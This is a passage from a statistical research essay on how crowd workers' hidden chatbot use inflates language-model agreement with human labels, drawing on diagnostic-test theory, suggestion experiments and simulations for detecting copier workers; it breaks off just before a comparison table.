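Inflation is negative when the tested model agrees with people more often than with the contaminating model. In most comparisons, however, leading models agree with each other more often than with people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change their minds. Agreement between pairs of models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 and was substantially higher than agreement between models and people.

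Hidden model answers inflate agreement partly because models spread their answers less widely than people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of models simulating survey respondents. On a question about whether people mostly try to be helpful, the most popular option drew 20% of the human answers, 39% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-5 mini's. Two models that favour the same option will match each other more often than two people will.

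If the model that supplied the hidden answers and the model being tested favour different options, contamination lowers measured agreement. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average answer was 0.56 human standard deviations less trusting than people's, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.49 more trusting. If GPT-5 mini had supplied 10% of the human answers, the distance between Gemini's average and the measured human average would have grown from 0.56 to about 0.61.

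Machidon and colleagues report another such case. Four open models agreed with one another 57.3% of the time on the reasons behind judgments of fairness, less than the 64.8% for people and models overall. At these rates, a *c* of 10% would lower the score by 0.0075. The comparison is only approximate because the 64.8% includes the leading models.

### Why more labels do not help

An agreement score based on a limited number of labels varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √[A(1 − A)/n] for n independent labels, or about 0.015 with 1,000 labels and an agreement of 0.65. The inflation at *c* = 1% is a sixth of the standard error, too small to detect in a dataset of this size. At 10% it is 1.7 standard errors, and at 30% it is five.

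Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but not the inflation, because the new labels contain the same proportion of pasted answers as the old ones. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.0015, while the inflation at *c* = 10% is still 0.025. The researcher would report a narrow 95% confidence interval, from about 0.672 to 0.678, that lies well above the true value of 0.65. With 1,000 labels, the interval would usually be wide enough to include the true value.

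These standard errors are somewhat too small for real datasets, in which one worker labels many items and several workers label the same one.

In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork calculated how many imperfect labels are worth one perfect label for testing a classifier, assuming that the person labelling makes mistakes at a known rate and independently of the classifier. In this easier case, more labels can make up for less accurate ones. For mistakes that are not independent, they derived upper and lower bounds on the classifier's true error rate. Pasted answers belong to this second case, because the tested model tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

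The same contamination raises Cohen's kappa by more than it raises raw agreement. If chance agreement is 0.5, kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so a rise in agreement from 0.65 to 0.675 raises kappa from 0.30 to 0.35.

### Majority labels

A pasted answer affects a majority label only if it changes the outcome of the vote. Let *p* be the share of people who would choose the model's answer unaided on an item with two options. Pasted answers raise that share among the recorded labels to (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*. With five raters, the chance that at least three of them chose the model's answer follows from the binomial formula:

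P(match) = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

Here *q* is the share of recorded labels that give the model's answer, so *q* equals *p* when nobody pastes. The table assumes the tested model and the contaminating model give the same answer and one label in ten is pasted.

| People who choose the model's answer | Match with single labels | Match with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
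| 40% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.32 → 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.991 → 0.994 |

Majority voting reduces the inflation when people mostly agree. If only one person in ten shares the model's opinion, pasted answers add 0.09 to the match with single labels but only 0.04 to the match with the majority. On contested items, voting increases the inflation. At *p* = 40%, pasted answers add 0.06 to the match with single labels and 0.11 to the match with the majority. For small amounts of contamination, voting starts to increase the inflation when about a quarter of people are in the minority.

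The effect on a whole benchmark therefore depends on its mix of items. Suppose that 90% of people share the model's answer on four-fifths of the items and 40% share it on the remaining fifth. At *c* = 10%, the inflation is 0.020 for single labels and 0.023 for majority labels, but with majority labels, more than 90% of it comes from the contested fifth. Removing the easy items to make the benchmark harder would raise the average inflation.

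If one of the five raters uses a chatbot for every answer, the chance that the majority matches the model on an item with *p* = 40% rises from 0.32 to 0.52.

In a very large panel, chance plays almost no part, and the majority label changes only if pasted answers push the model's side past 50%. This happens when

*c* > (0.5 − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

If 40% of people share the model's view, *c* has to exceed 16.7% to flip the majority, but if 49% do, 2% is enough. A *c* of 10% flips only items on which between 44.4% and 50% of people would have sided with the model, and a *c* of 1% flips almost none. Majority voting therefore protects a large panel with moderate contamination well, unless many of its items divide people almost evenly.

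### Averages and distributions

For correlations with average human ratings, write r(T,H) for the true correlation between the tested model and people, and r(T,M) and r(M,H) for the correlations of the contaminating model with the tested model and with people. Let *k* be the spread of the contaminating model's ratings across items, divided by the spread of the human averages. If enough people rate each item for chance to be negligible, then

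measured correlation = [(1 − *c*) · r(T,H) + *ck* · r(T,M)] / √[(1 − *c*)² + *c*²*k*² + 2*c*(1 − *c*)*k* · r(M,H)]

Suppose both models correlate with people at 0.70 and with each other at 0.95, and all the spreads are equal. At *c* = 10%, the numerator is 0.725, the same kind of weighted average as before. The denominator is 0.973, which is less than 1 because the human and model ratings partly cancel when averaged, leaving less variation for the tested model to account for. The resulting correlation is about 0.745, compared with 0.705 at *c* = 1% and 0.83 at *c* = 30%.

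For small values of *c*, a simpler formula is nearly as good:

inflation ≈ *ck* · [r(T,M) − r(T,H) · r(M,H)]

If the two models resembled each other only because each resembles people, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with people, here 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. Any resemblance beyond that inflates the measured correlation, which is therefore easier to inflate than the share of matching labels. If the models correlated at 0.70 with each other, the same as each does with people, the label formula would give no inflation, but at *c* = 10% the measured correlation would still rise to 0.72. It falls below the true correlation only when the models correlate with each other at less than about 0.5.

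The spread matters because a model that uses the ends of the scale shifts the averages more. If the contaminating model's ratings are one and a half times as spread out as people's, a *c* of 10% raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.76. High correlations have less room to rise. If both models correlate with people at 0.95 and with each other at 0.98, the same amount of contamination adds only 0.007.

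If the tested model and the model that wrote the hidden answers distribute their answers in the same way, the total variation distance between the tested model and the human data shrinks by the fraction *c*. Russo and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.25 for the best single models. That would become 0.225 if a tenth of the human answers came from a model with the same answer distribution. If the two models distribute their answers differently, the distance shrinks less and may grow.

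### The human ceiling barely moves

Pasted answers raise both human–human agreement and the model's score, but by very different amounts, so they distort the comparison between the two.

Two labels for the same item can both come from people, both come from a model, or come from one of each. If workers paste independently of one another,

measured human–human agreement = (1 − *c*)² · A(H,H) + 2*c*(1 − *c*) · A(H,M) + *c*² · A(M,M)

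Suppose people agree with each other 65% of the time, pasted answers agree with people 65% of the time, and two pasted answers agree with each other 95% of the time. At *c* = 10%, 81% of pairs consist of two people's own answers, 18% are mixed, and 1% consist of two pasted answers. Only the pairs of pasted answers agree more than 65% of the time, so the measured ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.653.

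The tested model's score, meanwhile, rises from 0.65 to 0.675. The researcher therefore finds that the model agrees with people more often than people agree with one another, although the two true rates are equal. At *c* = 30% the ceiling is 0.677 and the model's score is 0.725. The ceiling rises less because both answers in a compared pair must be pasted to raise it, whereas one pasted answer is enough to raise the model's score.

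A model's agreement with people can also exceed human–human agreement when no model-generated answers are hidden in the data. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), trained raters scored language learners' speech. One rater's scores correlated at only 0.39 with another's, but at about 0.6 with the average of all 80 raters. An average is steadier than any individual's scores, so a model that predicts it well will seem to beat people if its correlation with the average is compared with the 0.39. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which rates the quality of scientific figures, warns against that comparison. Its best system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, and pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because only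 the first measures agreement with an average.

A common way to set a fairer ceiling is to compare single raters with the average, as is done for the model. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) repeatedly samples one person's answers and correlates them with the pooled answers, and notes that models may still exceed the result because it is an estimate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one annotator at a time and testing whether the model or the missing person agrees better with those who remain. This treats the model and the person equally but does not remove the effect of pasted answers. With the figures above and *c* = 10%, the model's agreement rate with a remaining annotator would be 0.675, compared with 0.653 for the person left out. The paper acknowledges that a model might pass the test if the human annotators are weak.

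Nakamura and colleagues avoided the problem by doing the human coding themselves. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A score near or above the human ceiling therefore doesn't prove contamination, but it needs more scrutiny if the labels came from anonymous workers.

### The same problem in medicine

Doctors evaluate a new test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available method of telling who has the disease. They report the new test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The reference standard is often wrong, and its mistakes can make the new test look better or worse than it is.

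Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguish three ways this happens, and each has a counterpart in moral labels. Incorporation bias occurs when the new test's result is part of the reference. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this bias exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity, and it often occurs when the reference is a clinician's judgment, because the clinician may have used the test to reach it. The counterpart in moral labels is testing the same model that the workers consulted.

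Errors can also be correlated without such a leak. A dentist and an AI system that look at the same X-ray will both miss an infection that the X-ray does not show, and the system will get credit for agreeing. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. Even among patients who are all sick or all healthy, the test and the reference agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Testing a different model from the chatbot that workers used has the same effect if the two tend to make the same errors. Finally, a reference can contain errors unrelated to those of the test, such as those of a worker who clicks carelessly.

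A numerical example in Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, shows how much a test's apparent sensitivity can depend on the reference it is compared with. In the example, a fifth of patients have typhoid, and a new test detects 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of the rest. Blood culture, the usual reference, detects half of the cases and raises no false alarms. If the new test finds every case that blood culture finds, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. If the reference is instead right about 85% of both sick and healthy people, and its errors are independent of the new test's, the apparent sensitivity drops to 51%, because many of the "cases" the new test seems to miss are healthy people whom the reference has misclassified.

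Real studies show differences of similar size, though their causes are harder to separate. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a commercial system for finding infections at the roots of teeth. In one study, it had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another, a version of it had a sensitivity of 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan. The studies also used different patients and designs, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the difference.

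Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors* that shared mistakes raise a test's agreement with the reference, but can still leave its apparent accuracy too low. In one of their cases, the test and the reference each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their mistakes are moderately related. The test's measured sensitivity is then too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity.

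Moral labels can contain opposing errors in the same way. Suppose that 10% of the labels come from a model, another 10% from careless workers clicking at random, and the rest from attentive people. With the rates from the first illustration and two answer options, the measured agreement is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.66. This is close to the true value of 0.65 only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the researcher then removed the careless workers with attention checks, which a chatbot passes easily, the measured agreement would rise to 0.678, further from the true value.

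Medical statisticians expect tests that work in similar ways to share mistakes. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* analyses four tests for chlamydia and treats two of them as related because both amplify the bacterium's DNA. Language models from one family are the obvious equivalent of such related tests. Medical statisticians also know that shared mistakes can distort rankings. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference badly distorted the difference in sensitivity and specificity between two tests only when one test's mistakes closely followed those of the reference and the other's did not.

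### Correcting the score

If a researcher knows how much contamination there is, rearranging the first formula recovers the true agreement:

true agreement = [measured agreement − *c* · A(T,M)] / (1 − *c*)

If measured agreement is 0.675, *c* is 10% and A(T,M) is 0.90, this gives 0.585/0.9, or 0.65. This again assumes that the workers who paste would otherwise have given typical answers, and that they paste evenly across items.

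Researchers rarely know either input. They need *c* for their own dataset, which can differ greatly from a platform's average. To measure A(T,M), they need to know which chatbots the workers used and how the workers worded their requests, and they have to repeat the measurement for every model they test. Correcting with a wrong guess can add as much error as the contamination. If *c* is really 1%, the measured score is 0.6525, and correcting for 10% gives 0.625. That is 0.025 too low, whereas the uncorrected score was only 0.0025 too high.

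Reporting a range is safer. Setting A(T,M) to 1 gives the lowest true agreement compatible with an assumed *c*. For a score of 0.675 and a *c* of 10%, that is 0.639. A corrected agreement above 1 means that at least one assumption is wrong. The correction also divides the sampling error by 1 − *c*, but this matters little unless contamination is severe, since the error grows by only 43% even at *c* = 30%.

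Evaluators already use a similar correction when they openly use a model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The evaluator uses a calibration set with trusted labels to estimate how often the judge marks correct answers as correct and incorrect answers as incorrect. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, and an evaluator can reuse the calibration for other models only if the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that the correction will be off if the judge's mistakes cluster on the items that carry the most weight. The correction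 also assumes that the trusted labels come from humans. If crowd workers used a chatbot to help produce them, the calibration will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Medical corrections have a more serious weakness for this purpose, because they can fail when the test and the reference share mistakes. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated two methods that adjust a test's accuracy using the known accuracy of the reference. The better one recovered the true values when the test and the reference made mistakes independently, though it gave some impossible results when the disease was very rare or very common. Both methods failed when the mistakes were shared. Knowing how often the human reference is wrong is therefore not enough to correct for shared mistakes. The formula for pasted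 answers can deal with them only because it includes A(T,M), the quantity that researchers find hardest to measure.

Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that the remedy is in a study's design rather than in later adjustment. For moral labels, that could mean asking some people the same questions in a room without chatbots and scoring the model only against their answers. This method doesn't require a value for *c* or A(T,M), but it requires many people. With 100 supervised labels, the standard error is about 0.048, nearly twice the inflation at *c* = 10%, and reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 2,300 independent labels.

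## Experiments in which raters saw a model's suggestions

The formulas for inflated agreement treat every label as either a person's own or a model's, but many workers probably read a chatbot's answer, think about it and then choose a label. Researchers can measure how much this changes people's answers by openly showing raters a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara also measured how much the suggestions raise the model's score, so their experiment is the closest to covert model use.

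### Tagging conversations with GPT-4's help

The researchers hired 410 workers on Prolific (the abstract of the published version says 350) to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes. The main set of 200 excerpts came from small group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Most workers tagged 20 excerpts, and five workers tagged each excerpt. A label counted as the crowd's answer if at least three of the five chose it. The task was subjective, and in a trial run agreement among people was low to medium, depending on the label.

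GPT-4 had already tagged every excerpt once. A control group did not see its tags, and three other groups saw them in different forms: a plain list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that it came from AI, or the suggested options already highlighted in the form. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers also tried GPT-4's suggestions on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, where workers found them about as helpful.

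The suggestions had a large effect. The table gives the share of the model's tags that the crowd also chose.

| Raters who had to choose the tag | Control group, GPT-4's tags | Workers who saw GPT-4's tags | Workers who saw Llama's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of displaying GPT-4's tags. Workers still followed the suggestions when told that the tags came from AI. This is relevant to covert use, because a worker who opens a chatbot also knows where the answer comes from.

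These shares also give a range for how many of GPT-4's tags each worker chose. Adding up the shares for at least one, two, three, four and five raters gives the average number of raters who chose a tag. The shares for one and two are missing, but each must lie between the share for three and 100%. On average, an unaided worker therefore chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's tags, and a worker who saw them chose between 65% and 78%. Workers who saw the suggestions did review them, and rejected at least a fifth.

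Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that the crowd also applied) and recall (the share of the crowd's tags that the model also applied). F1 suits tasks in which most labels don't apply to most items, because it ignores tags that neither the model nor the crowd applied. A simple count of matches would give the model credit for those.

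F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model applies the label "Employers" to ten excerpts and the crowd applies it to eight, and six excerpts get it from both, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The scores below are averages over the 20 labels.

| Model scored | Reference | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unaided workers | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | Workers who saw GPT-4's tags | 0.79 |
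| Llama | Unaided workers | 0.44 |
| Llama | Workers who saw Llama's tags | 0.79 |
| Llama | GPT-4's own tags | 0.62 |

GPT-4's tags are identical in the first two rows, so the whole gain of 0.32 comes from comparing them with assisted instead of unaided labels. The gain was largest where the model had disagreed most with people. On the seven labels where GPT-4 scored below 0.40 against unaided workers, it gained 0.43 on average, and on "Health Education & Support" it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On the five labels where it already scored above 0.60, it gained 0.18. An evaluator who used the assisted labels would have missed most of the model's largest disagreements with unaided workers.

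The suggestions also changed what the crowd seemed to think about vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19 excerpts in which the speaker based a decision on data, compared with four found by unaided workers.

The bottom row of the table matters most for covert use, because workers often consult a different model from the one under test. GPT-4 and Llama come from different developers, yet they matched each other much better than either matched unaided people. (The appendix also prints F1 scores for individual labels that average only 0.44, but the precision and recall figures beside them do give 0.62, so the printed scores are probably wrong.)

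Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how Llama scored against labels made with GPT-4's help, or how GPT-4 scored against labels made with Llama's help. The other scores allow a rough estimate of the first figure. GPT-4's help moved GPT-4's own score about 60% of the way from 0.47 to a perfect 1. If it also moved Llama's score 60% of the way from 0.44 to 0.62, Llama would score about 0.55, a gain of 0.11, or about a third of GPT-4's gain. F1 scores do not combine linearly, so the true figure could be quite different. The researchers released their annotations, which should be enough to calculate it.

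### Why multiplying 0.32 by *c* gives the wrong answer

Every rater in the assisted groups saw suggestions for every excerpt, whereas in most datasets a chatbot influences only a small share of the labels. The gain can't be scaled down in proportion, from 0.32 to 0.032 at a *c* of 10%, because the linear formula is for single labels and these scores are based on majority votes. A majority vote often cancels the effect when only one of the five raters uses a chatbot, but it can't when all five see the same suggestion and their labels tend to shift in the same direction.

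Suppose 10% of people would choose a certain tag unaided and 70% would choose it after seeing a model suggest it. If all five raters see the suggestion, the chance that at least three choose the tag rises from 0.01 to 0.84. If each rater has a 10% chance of seeing it, the chance of a majority rises to 0.03. That gain is about 0.02, while a tenth of the gain when all five see the suggestion would be 0.08. For a tag that 40% would choose unaided and 80% with the suggestion, the gain is 0.07, slightly more than a tenth of the gain when all five see it, which would be 0.06.

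The 0.32 increase is extreme for other reasons too. The researchers scored GPT-4 on the same tags that workers had seen, whereas an evaluator will usually test a newer or different model. GPT-4 also started from a low score, so it had plenty of room to rise. On the simple moral verdicts collected by Machidon and colleagues, leading models already matched the majority label about 88% of the time, so changing the reference labels could add at most 0.12. Tagging themes is more like the harder questions in that study, where people and models often chose different reasons for a verdict.

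The experiment may in one respect understate the effect of covert use. Its workers had not asked for help, and they accepted only 65% to 78% of the suggestions they saw. A worker who opens a chatbot to save effort may accept close to 100%.

The usual quality checks would not have caught the influence. Workers failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who saw GPT-4's tags spent longer on each excerpt than the control group (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), although they also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

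### Moral verdicts, opinions and emissions tables

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found little sign that people hold on to their moral views more firmly than to their views about the themes in a conversation. In May 2023 they asked people online whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,269 participants who could later recall the advice and who had given it.

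When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger and gave an argument, 70% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it advised against it. The gap was wider when ChatGPT gave no argument, at 77% compared with 23%. The verdict therefore depended on the advice for at least 43% of participants when it came with an argument and 54% when it didn't. Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have said without it.

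The bare recommendation, which is the part a hurried worker would copy, was enough to sway participants. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. But ChatGPT gave opposite advice when the same question was worded slightly differently. If workers receive conflicting answers from their chatbots, their labels will not consistently favour one verdict, and a later model will have less of a pattern to match.

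*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. The study had no comparison group that read arguments from a person, so the arguments may matter more than their source. Because the counterarguments opposed whatever each participant said first, the study shows that a model can change people's minds, but not that it draws them towards the model's own answers.

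Shaw and Nave let people decide whether to consult an AI assistant, whereas participants in the experiments above had no choice about seeing the model's opinion. Their setup is closer to that of a worker with a chatbot open in another tab. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which 1,372 people answered an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. When the researchers made the assistant give faulty advice, people did worse than those who had no assistant, yet consulting it still made them more confident. The questions have correct answers that people could have worked out, so a preference for the model's judgment on a matter of taste cannot explain the result.

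A more routine task gave similar results. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Prolific workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. Checking moral labels is closer to the second kind of problem, because it can't be done by comparing two numbers.

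Workers who had earlier expressed favourable views of AI let more errors through. People who secretly use chatbots for studies are probably more favourable to AI than average, so experiments on ordinary workers may underestimate how readily these people accept suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters can overstate the quality of labels when all the raters have seen the same suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues observed this effect. When the form highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, all five raters chose 38% of them, compared with 8% in the control group.

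Some studies have found much less influence. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelled posts for hate speech with hints from a model, then labelled 500 new posts without hints. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. This is some evidence that the hints didn't make the annotators' answers much more alike, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with the model in each case, which is the more important comparison.

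In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled opinions in tweets while seeing a model's suggestions. The researchers knew that people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (the anchoring effect), but the students corrected many labels and seemed fairly resistant to the model's errors. Language models were much weaker in 2021, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot.

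Real stakes may also weaken the effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision about helping others after discussing it with a chatbot, with another participant or not at all. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither source changed what they did when the decision affected their pay. Workers' pay doesn't depend on which moral label they choose, so this result offers only limited reassurance about labelling.

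Expertise might also help, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In one condition of *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), professional assessors judged whether passages answered a search query after seeing labels from UMBRELA, a tool that makes such judgments with a language model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that the study found no obvious benefit over using UMBRELA's labels without review. The assessors may have accepted most of the suggestions, or the labels may already have been good enough for ranking search systems.

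These experiments make it likely that a worker who consults a chatbot about a moral question will often end up with its answer, even if they intend to decide for themselves. The experiments don't provide a single acceptance rate to use in a calculation, because the rate depends on how strongly people hold their views, how plausible the suggestion is and whether they wanted help.

### Whose answer is it?

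Counting these answers as contaminated can reasonably be disputed, because a person who reads a suggestion, agrees with it and clicks the matching option has made a judgment. People often ask for advice before making up their minds, and we still consider the resulting opinions their own. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice swayed people about as much when it was attributed to "a moral advisor" as when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

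For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on what each person had said, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said one reason was that it expressed their opinion better.

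In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin asks when researchers should stop treating AI help as contamination and accept it as part of how people normally respond. The answer depends on what a study is trying to measure, which Lin calls the "target cognitive system". For moral labels, that could be a person alone or a person with a chatbot. More than a billion people use AI, so it is sensible to study the second.

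This argument settles who owns the answer, but a human reference can test a model only if it is independent of that model. In the bridge dilemma, the majority label would be "right" among people who saw ChatGPT's reasoned advice to push the stranger, and "wrong" among those who saw the opposite advice. A model that repeated the advice would match the majority in both groups. Most people who answer this dilemma unaided say that pushing the stranger is wrong, and only a reference made of unaided answers would count against a model that disagreed.

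Researchers who evaluate search engines have shown the same problem when a model is used openly. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) describes a test in which UMBRELA's labels were used first to reorder each system's search results and then to score them. The reordering improved the results when measured against human labels, but by much less than UMBRELA's labels indicated. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the best systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 against human labels. The systems also ranked differently under the two sets of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

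When someone approves an answer, that is also weaker evidence than it seems that they would have given it unaided. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped with. These readers rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The AI versions also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. All three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on most of these qualities, so the change might also raise measured agreement for a rival developer's model.

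The writers did not want to seem more extreme, but in a follow-up experiment, warning them about this did not make them edit more. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but their writing assistant, which was designed to favour one side of an issue, chose which ideas they saw. That selection should matter less when every answer option is on the screen, although Schroeder's workers could see all 20 labels and still followed the suggestions.

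Researchers who want to know how people answer with the help of chatbots should record who used which model and on which questions. When people use chatbots covertly, the data mix aided and unaided answers in unknown proportions, so they don't show how people answer either alone or with chatbots.

Some changes of mind last, and those new opinions belong in the human reference. *Reactive Writers* cites earlier work in which a biased autocomplete tool changed the attitudes people later reported. Researchers could separate lasting changes from answers taken from the model by asking the same people again some weeks later, without a chatbot.

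## Simulations that mix model answers into human data

Unlike the experiments with open suggestions, a simulation can recreate a crowd in which only some workers consult a chatbot. Researchers take answers they believe to be human, replace a chosen share with a model's answers, and run the same analysis on the original and altered data.

Simulations make inflation easy to measure because the researcher sets *c* and still has the answers that were replaced. Inflation is the difference between the scores before and after the replacement. If the original data already contained hidden model answers, this difference will be slightly too low. For example, if 5% of the labels were already pasted from a model, the gap of 0.25 in the earlier illustration would shrink to about 0.24.

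The weakness of these simulations is that researchers have to assume how workers cheat. Most simulated workers copy one model's raw output on every question, whereas the donated chat histories suggest that real workers usually consult ChatGPT about particular questions.

### Toxic comments and preferred answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues ran a detailed simulation with bounded responses in their paper on contaminated crowdsourcing data. They wanted to know whether a researcher with no text to inspect could spot workers who copy a model.

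They used two collections of subjective labels. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments about political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people on Prolific compared two models' answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, from one answer being clearly better to the other clearly better. It has 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two ordinary labellers and two experts. Neither collection contains moral vignettes, though calling a comment hateful comes close to a moral judgment.

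GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Phi and Mistral) each answered every question three times. The researchers then replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who copied all their answers from one of these models, so the copiers' share of the workers was roughly equal to *c*. To make the crowd more realistic, they also added up to 20% who answered at random and up to 20% who gave the most common label nine times out of ten.

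### Do two workers still agree after allowing for the model?

Someone who pays for labels can judge workers by how often they agree with their peers. A worker who copies a good model may do well on this check, because the model often gives the popular answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore score workers on the agreement that remains after allowing for what the model would have said. For a yes-or-no label, the method works as follows:

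1. The researcher has a model label the comments and sorts them into two piles, those the model calls toxic and those it doesn't.
2. The researcher takes a comment from one pile and checks whether the worker and a peer gave it the same label. A match earns the worker a point.
3. The researcher compares the worker's label for that comment with the peer's label for a different comment in the same pile. A match here costs a point, because it has nothing to do with what either comment says.
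4. The researcher averages the results over many such pairs, weighting each pile by its size.

Suppose the model labels 100 of 200 comments toxic and the rest non-toxic, and 80% of people's labels in each group match the model's. Suppose also that two honest workers give the same comment the same label 78% of the time. A worker who copies the model's labels will agree with an honest worker 80% of the time, and so will look better than the honest workers.

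Within the "toxic" pile, however, the copier labels every comment toxic. That label matches the peer's 80% of the time whether or not they are labelling the same comment, so the copier scores 0.80 − 0.80, or zero. Two honest workers would match 78% of the time on the same comment and 68% of the time on different comments (0.8² + 0.2²), so they score 0.10. That 0.10 reflects differences between comments that people notice and the model's labels don't capture.

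On a scale with more options, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict, even if they aren't identical.

The real data showed a similar reversal. In the preference comparisons, GPT-4's answers were more closely associated with people's answers than two experts' answers were with each other. The researchers measured association with a form of mutual information, which is zero when one answer provides no information about the other. After they controlled for a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the human labellers' answers were more closely associated with each other than with GPT-4's.

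Adjusting for one set of GPT-4 answers did not always account for everything that copiers have in common. Even after adjusting for the first set, two further sets of GPT-4's preference answers had an association of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people. Two workers who both copied GPT-4 could therefore make each other look reliable.

### How well the score finds copiers

The researchers evaluated each method by its AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The fakes included the random and lazy workers as well as the copiers.

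When the copiers used GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, the new score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the alternatives had AUCs of 0.45 or lower, so they ranked a fake worker above a real one more often than not.

The advantage depended on which model the workers copied. The table compares the new score with two alternatives on the preference data: simple agreement with peers, and expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm that estimates the right answers and each worker's error rate together.

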